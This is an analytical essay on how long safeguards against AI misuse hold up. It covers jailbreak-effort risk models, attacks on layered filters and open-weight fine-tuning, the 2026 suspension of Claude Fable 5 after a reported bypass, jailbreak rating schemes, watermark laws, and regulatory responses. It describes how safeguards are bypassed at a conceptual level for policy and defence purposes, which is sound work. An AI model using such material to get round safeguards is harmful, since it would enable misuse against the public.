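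A developer who tests only the protected model could therefore miss nearly all the increase in danger from one generation to the next. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is a rough measure. They measure accuracy with harmless multiple-choice questions, and a model may be worse at giving real help with a weapon. Their method also adds no new skills to the model, so it does not measure what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

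If the unprotected model is acceptably safe, the developer can publish it without relying on the safeguard. Otherwise, the decision depends on how long the safeguard will last.

### From attack effort to risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how the developer of a hosted model could build one from measurements of how much effort attacks take. Its example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

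Experts first write requests that an attacker would need to make. Paid testers then try to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how many each tester gets answered in a given time. A separate test estimates how much time an attacker would lose when the developer closes their accounts.

The next step is to work out how many people would give up. The expected harm per year is

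R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards change p. If a novice uses Q requests a day and needs time E(r) to get r of them past the safeguards, then

p_protected( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unprotected( r/Q )

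A novice who keeps going has the same chance of success as without the safeguards, but needs more time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work takes 20 days and evading the safeguards adds another 40. If half of novices would keep going for 20 days but only a tenth would for 60, the safeguards stop four in five of those who would otherwise have finished the work.

The developer repeats the calculation for a world without the model and subtracts the result to get the risk the model adds. It releases the model only if this added risk is below a threshold chosen in advance.

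A universal jailbreak can quickly make the estimate wrong, because once people share it, E(r) almost stops growing with the number of requests. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, watch for jailbreaks on the internet and black markets, and correct the system within a month if the risk is about to pass the threshold. In one simulation, the risk took three months to reach the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices needed time to complete their projects.

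The month is an arbitrary placeholder and the three months come from example settings, so neither shows how fast real developers respond or how slowly real risks grow. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also don't settle how to handle harms that need only a few requests or a few days. Still, a developer using this argument has to state its assumptions about attackers, which it wouldn't have to do if it only reported a low jailbreak rate.

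The argument has to change for open weights, because the developer cannot correct the system after release. The developer would have to show beforehand that the safeguard will last as long as required. If skilled attackers spend 100 hours a month on the safeguard, the developer would need about 1,700 hours of failed attacks by equally capable people to claim even odds that it lasts four months. The same claim for one year would take three times as many hours.

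### Releasing a model whose safeguard will probably fail

A model may be worth releasing even if its safeguard will probably fail. AISI points out that people can run open-weight models without sending data to anyone, adapt them to their own work, and rely on them not to change. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. These benefits begin on the day of release and continue after the safeguard fails.

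Defenders can also use the models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the organization SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The benefit therefore depends on whether defenders or attackers can use the model first.

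A safeguard that eventually fails may still provide a useful delay. Toner opposes trying to stop dangerous capabilities from ever spreading, but values delays of months or years that let society adapt. The delay is useful only if people prepare during it, and they have less reason to prepare if the developer describes a safeguard that lasts four months as permanent.

Raising the cost of an attack is a weaker argument for open weights than it first appears. If breaking the safeguard takes $10,000 of work, most people will not try, but that cost protects the public only until someone pays it and posts the altered weights. After that, everyone else can download them.

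Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that it is far too early to dismiss tamper-resistant designs. That is a good reason to invest in them, but a developer cannot conclude from it that the current design will last.

Developers can also combine safeguards so that an attacker has to defeat several. Suppose our developer adds a second safeguard that also has a 43 percent chance of failing within four months. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that time is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18 percent. If every attack that defeats one also defeats the other, the chance is still 43 percent.

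Safeguards inside the same weights are unlikely to be independent, since an attacker can alter all of them by fine-tuning. When Glarou and Jaggi added RMU to data filtering, undoing the protection took only 50% more text. Filters outside the weights might fail for different reasons, but users of an open-weight model can switch them off.

Even on hosted systems, layers can share weaknesses. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a model with filters on both its inputs and its outputs. Conventional attacks never succeeded on a set of requests about catastrophic harms, but an attack designed to defeat the layers succeeded 71 percent of the time when the attackers could see which layer had stopped them. It succeeded 33 percent of the time when they developed it on a different system and had no such information about the target. Commercial filters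 may be stronger than the ones in this experiment, but McKenzie and colleagues are right to recommend testing the layers together, because multiplying their separate failure rates assumes that they fail independently, which a developer needs to prove.

A developer can also wait before publishing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release in which a developer makes a model more open as it demonstrates safety. If the required lifetime is 12 months today, our developer could host the model for eight months and then publish the weights with four months remaining. If the method is still unbroken by then, its chance of lasting long enough would be more than half, compared with 18 to 24 percent if the developer published now.

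Hosting the model would not test the method, because users could not tamper with its weights. During those eight months, the developer could apply the method to a less capable model, publish its weights, and pay outsiders to attack it. If they succeed, the developer can still change its plans for the capable model.

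## What an unbroken record can support in regulation

A developer who doubts a safeguard can postpone one release, but a regulator needs a rule that works for many developers. The regulator must decide in advance what kind of failure justifies taking a model away from its users. In June 2026, the US government made that decision without such a rule.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organizations. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) to block dangerous hacking work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026),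 government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to do so without providing details of the threat.

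That afternoon Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern, but that the company understood the reason to be a bypass.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the directive followed Amazon's report and describes the findings. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that, in its own tests, three less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

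The government's side comes mostly from unnamed sources. Axios' sources said that Amazon had gained access to Mythos capabilities that threatened national security. An official said that no other model had exceeded the standard Mythos set. Another source accused Anthropic of dismissing the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirming that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable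 5.

The comparison with other models, the 99 percent figure and CAISI's verdict all come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in them. The comparison has some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report when Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had only asked what ordinary defenders would ask.

The 99 percent figure, even if accurate, is weak evidence of the filter's general strength. It measures how well the filter stops one known technique that it was trained to stop, and many defenses that were later broken had passed similar tests. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable 5 can still find the flaws in Amazon's report, because the filter only recognizes and reroutes the request.

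### Whether a narrow bypass counts

If any bypass counts as a break, hardly any model could stay on the market. Anthropic argued that this standard would halt new releases by every leading developer. The argument is self-serving but probably correct, since AISI had already reported universal jailbreaks, a much worse kind of failure, in every system it had tested. If nearly every model fails a test, a regulator can't use it to identify the dangerous ones.

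Counting only universal jailbreaks has the opposite fault. It leaves out narrow bypasses, and one of those may be enough to cause serious harm if it reveals, say, an unknown flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use. The word "universal" is also open to interpretation. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that Fable 5's model card records a jailbreak by AISI. The testers developed it within hours for single exchanges and extended it within days to longer autonomous work. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement if the jailbreak unlocked too few kinds of request to count as universal, but then the clean record depends heavily on how the company defined the word.

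The record also had limited value for forecasting. Suppose the testing came to 3,000 hours. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of the first 100 million spent an hour attacking it, they would add another 1,000 hours. Most of them would be less skilled than the testers, but a regulator still could not have inferred from the record that Fable 5 would stay free of universal jailbreaks for long. The record set no limit on the rate of narrow jailbreaks.

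Anthropic had claimed only that bypasses would be either narrow or very expensive to find, so on the strict definition a narrow one was not a break. But it did not publish its detailed list of what the classifiers should block until July, after the suspension. There, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk work, which the classifiers often block as a precaution, and writing exploits as high-risk work, which they are meant to stop. By Anthropic's own categories, the flaws that Fable 5 found were a minor matter, but the single exploit was a real, though perhaps harmless, failure of the filter.

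If Anthropic had filed that list with the government before launch, officials could have checked Amazon's report against it. They would still have needed a way to judge how much harm the failure could do.

### Scoring how bad a bypass is

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In November 2026 it published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which rates bypasses of cyber safeguards. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum is taking comments until December 21. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3, and notes that the Forum advises against relying on them yet.

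| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
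| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. Their sum gives a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits that rating. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's bypass scores zero for capability gain and would get the lowest rating, however easy it was to find.

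Capability gain is measured against the tools available at the time, so the score for the same bypass can fall as tools improve. Anthropic, whose July draft has a very similar structure, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The same reasoning applies to how long a safeguard needs to last.

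Under this baseline, if one developer sells an equally capable model with poor safeguards, its competitors' failures look minor, because bypassing their safeguards gains an attacker less. A regulator who uses the scores would also have to act against the poorly protected model, or one careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

The ease-of-discovery score bears most directly on how long a safeguard will last. Suppose skilled attackers spend 100 hours a month on a model. Someone else will find a bypass in about three months if it takes an average of 300 hours to find, but in about a day if it takes three hours. The developer therefore has much less time to repair the second bypass, even if both unlock the same thing. Once a bypass is published, it scores 3 however much work it originally took, because anyone can look it up.

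The score describes a bypass that somebody has already found, so it doesn't predict when the next one will be found. A series of scores would be more informative. If the bypasses reported against a hosted model become steadily harder to find while testers put in the same effort, its break rate is probably falling. If easy ones keep turning up, repairs are probably blocking individual tricks without fixing the underlying weakness.

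### Laws that require a watermark

Watermark rules raise the same problem, because lawmakers have made marking compulsory while researchers keep removing the marks. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Systems on the market before that date have until December 2, 2026 to comply.

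A voluntary EU code of practice is meant to supply the detail. Its first draft, from December 2025, stated that no single marking technique was sufficient. Under the draft, providers would combine an invisible watermark with signed metadata (information attached to the file) and offer free detection tools.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound from systems with more than a million monthly users, but not text. Providers must include a hidden disclosure that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible, and must offer a free detector. A 2025 amendment delayed the start date from January to August 2, 2026. From January 2027, large online platforms must also look for this hidden data and show users what they find.

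Neither law specifies a watermarking scheme, so developers are not legally bound to one that has been broken. They must switch to a better one if that is feasible. If it is not, the phrase "technically feasible" allows them to comply with a mark that a determined person can remove. The results of the 2024 removal contest suggest that this may often be the case. Pictures already in circulation keep the old mark either way.

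The laws may also cause the marks they require to fail sooner, because people will have more reason to remove a mark once California makes large websites check for it. A free detector helps honest testers, but it also lets a forger keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. California allows providers to limit access to the detector for security reasons, which will slow forgers somewhat.

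Open-weight models are even harder to cover. If a provider in California learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, but this does not delete the licensee's copy of the model.

Under these conditions a mandatory watermark can still label the output of most people, who make no effort to hide it, but it can't show that an unmarked picture is genuine. Suppose 500 of 1,000 pictures are machine-made and all 500 were marked, but forgers have removed the mark from 100 of them. There are then 600 unmarked pictures, and a court or newspaper that treated the missing mark as proof that a picture is genuine would be wrong about one in six of them.

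### Approval that expires

After the suspension of Fable 5, an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime." If governments approve models based on their safeguards, they could make each approval expire after a fixed period unless the developer shows that the safeguards still hold.

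The record of past breaks gives a rough idea of how long an approval should last if it is based only on a clean record. The methods that were not watermarks averaged one break every 7.3 months. At that rate, the chance that someone publicly breaks a method before its approval ends is 34 percent for a three-month approval, 56 percent for six months and 81 percent for a year.

Short approval terms are expensive if each renewal requires serious testing. If a safeguard faces 300 hours of skilled attack a month, a developer would need about 3,900 hours of failed attacks to claim even odds that it will last three months. At $200 an hour, that testing would cost $780,000. A leading company can afford this, but a university group or small firm probably can't. The cost falls if neither the safeguard nor the known attacks have changed since the last approval, because the earlier hours still count,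 but the renewal then adds little information.

A known expiry date would at least let customers plan, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access within hours. This partly answers the objection developers will raise, that an expiring approval makes it risky for customers to build on a model. The rule does very little for open-weight models, because downloaded copies keep working after the approval ends. For these models, a regulator would have to judge before release whether the safeguard will last for the whole required lifetime, and could use expiry only to stop new models from relying on the same method.

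### Retesting when attacks improve

A fixed date does not reflect what attackers have learned. In January 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The rule of three puts the upper limit for similar attackers at about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours. In February, AISI published boundary point jailbreaking, a new technique that uses only the model's responses to construct a signal of how close a refused prompt came to working. Attackers on a hosted model usually get no such signal.

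In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours. CNAS connects the two events but does not show that the testers used the new technique, and GPT-5.5 is another company's model. Even so, the January result covered only the kinds of attack that existed in January. An approval based on that result would have needed review within weeks.

The rule needs a trigger that the two sides can't argue about for months. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a numbered list of documented attacks that other leading developers already defend against. A regulator could require every approved model to be retested whenever a new version of such a list appears.

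Passing the standard would prove little, and FAR.AI itself calls it a floor. Developers would also learn to block the listed attacks, just as earlier designers passed tests built from old prompts. The retest therefore has to give outsiders some hours to attack the particular safeguard and adapt their attacks to it.

Researchers publish new attacks constantly, so requiring a retest after every one would keep developers testing without end. The rule could reasonably require a retest only after an attack has defeated at least one comparable safeguard and an independent body has reproduced the result. A hosted model could stay available during the test unless the attack unlocks something that other models don't provide, so the rule need not delay any release. If the model has open weights, a failed retest comes too late to repair it, but can still warn the people who would have to deal with the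 misuse.

### A duty to report breaks

A regulator can respond only to breaks it hears about. Barton-Cooper writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 he sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Developers also grade the reports they accept, usually by unpublished criteria, and have reason to grade them leniently. The risk of lawsuits may even make it safer for a company to leave a warning unanswered, since a written record could later be used to show negligence.

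A reporting system could improve on the handling of Amazon's finding, which reached the White House by telephone. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence at first. CNAS proposes a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other models, rate its severity and then choose a response, from a patch to a shutdown. The agencies could then have tested Anthropic's main defense within days by trying the jailbreak on other models, without relying on the company's word.

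Barton-Cooper would give much of this work to an independent clearinghouse, modeled on one that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. The new clearinghouse would notify every affected developer at once, give them a limited time to make repairs, and publish statistics on how often models fail and how quickly developers fix them. Those figures would fill the largest gap in the forecasts for hosted models, which is how often breaks happen without public knowledge.

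A duty to report also has drawbacks. A central store of working jailbreaks would be a target for thieves. A developer that looks hard for failures will have more to report than one that doesn't, so a regulator who punished high counts would discourage testing. The duty would have to include accepting reports from outsiders and protecting those who make them in good faith. Reporting would also miss the breaks that criminals and states keep to themselves. But it delays releases less than the other rules do, because nearly all the work happens after a model is available.

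### Naming the outcome

Rules can require a particular safeguard or a particular result. A law that required circuit breakers in June 2024 would have been out of date by August. The EU and California avoided this problem in their watermark laws by describing what the mark should achieve, though the phrase "as far as technically feasible" leaves the required strength undefined.

The Fable 5 case shows how a regulator's focus can shift from an outcome to a method. The government was concerned that people could reach Mythos's hacking abilities, but the repair that Anthropic described most precisely was a filter against one technique. A condition aimed at the outcome would depend on whether skilled testers, with a stated number of hours and stated access, can get hacking help from Fable 5 that weaker models don't give. CAISI's tests may have examined this, but Anthropic's summary of them contains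 no figures.

For an open-weight model, a regulator could require that outsiders with the weights and a fixed budget fail to get more dangerous help from it than existing open-weight models already provide. A developer could meet this requirement with tamper resistance, by filtering the training data, or by showing that the model is too weak to need either. The rule would still be usable if one of these methods were broken.

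The main drawback of a rule that requires a result is uncertainty. A small developer can tell in advance whether it has installed a required filter, but not whether its model will survive expert attack. Measuring the result is also harder than checking for a component, since there is no agreed unit for attack effort or dangerous help. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by keeping a list of methods they presume adequate and removing a method as soon as someone reproduces a successful attack on it.

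The delay to useful releases would be noticeable but limited. The six-month-old method needs 1,700 hours of attack to support a four-month claim. Ten people working full time could complete those hours in a little over four weeks, for about $340,000 at the same hourly rate. If the method fails during those weeks, the developer still has the only copy of the weights.
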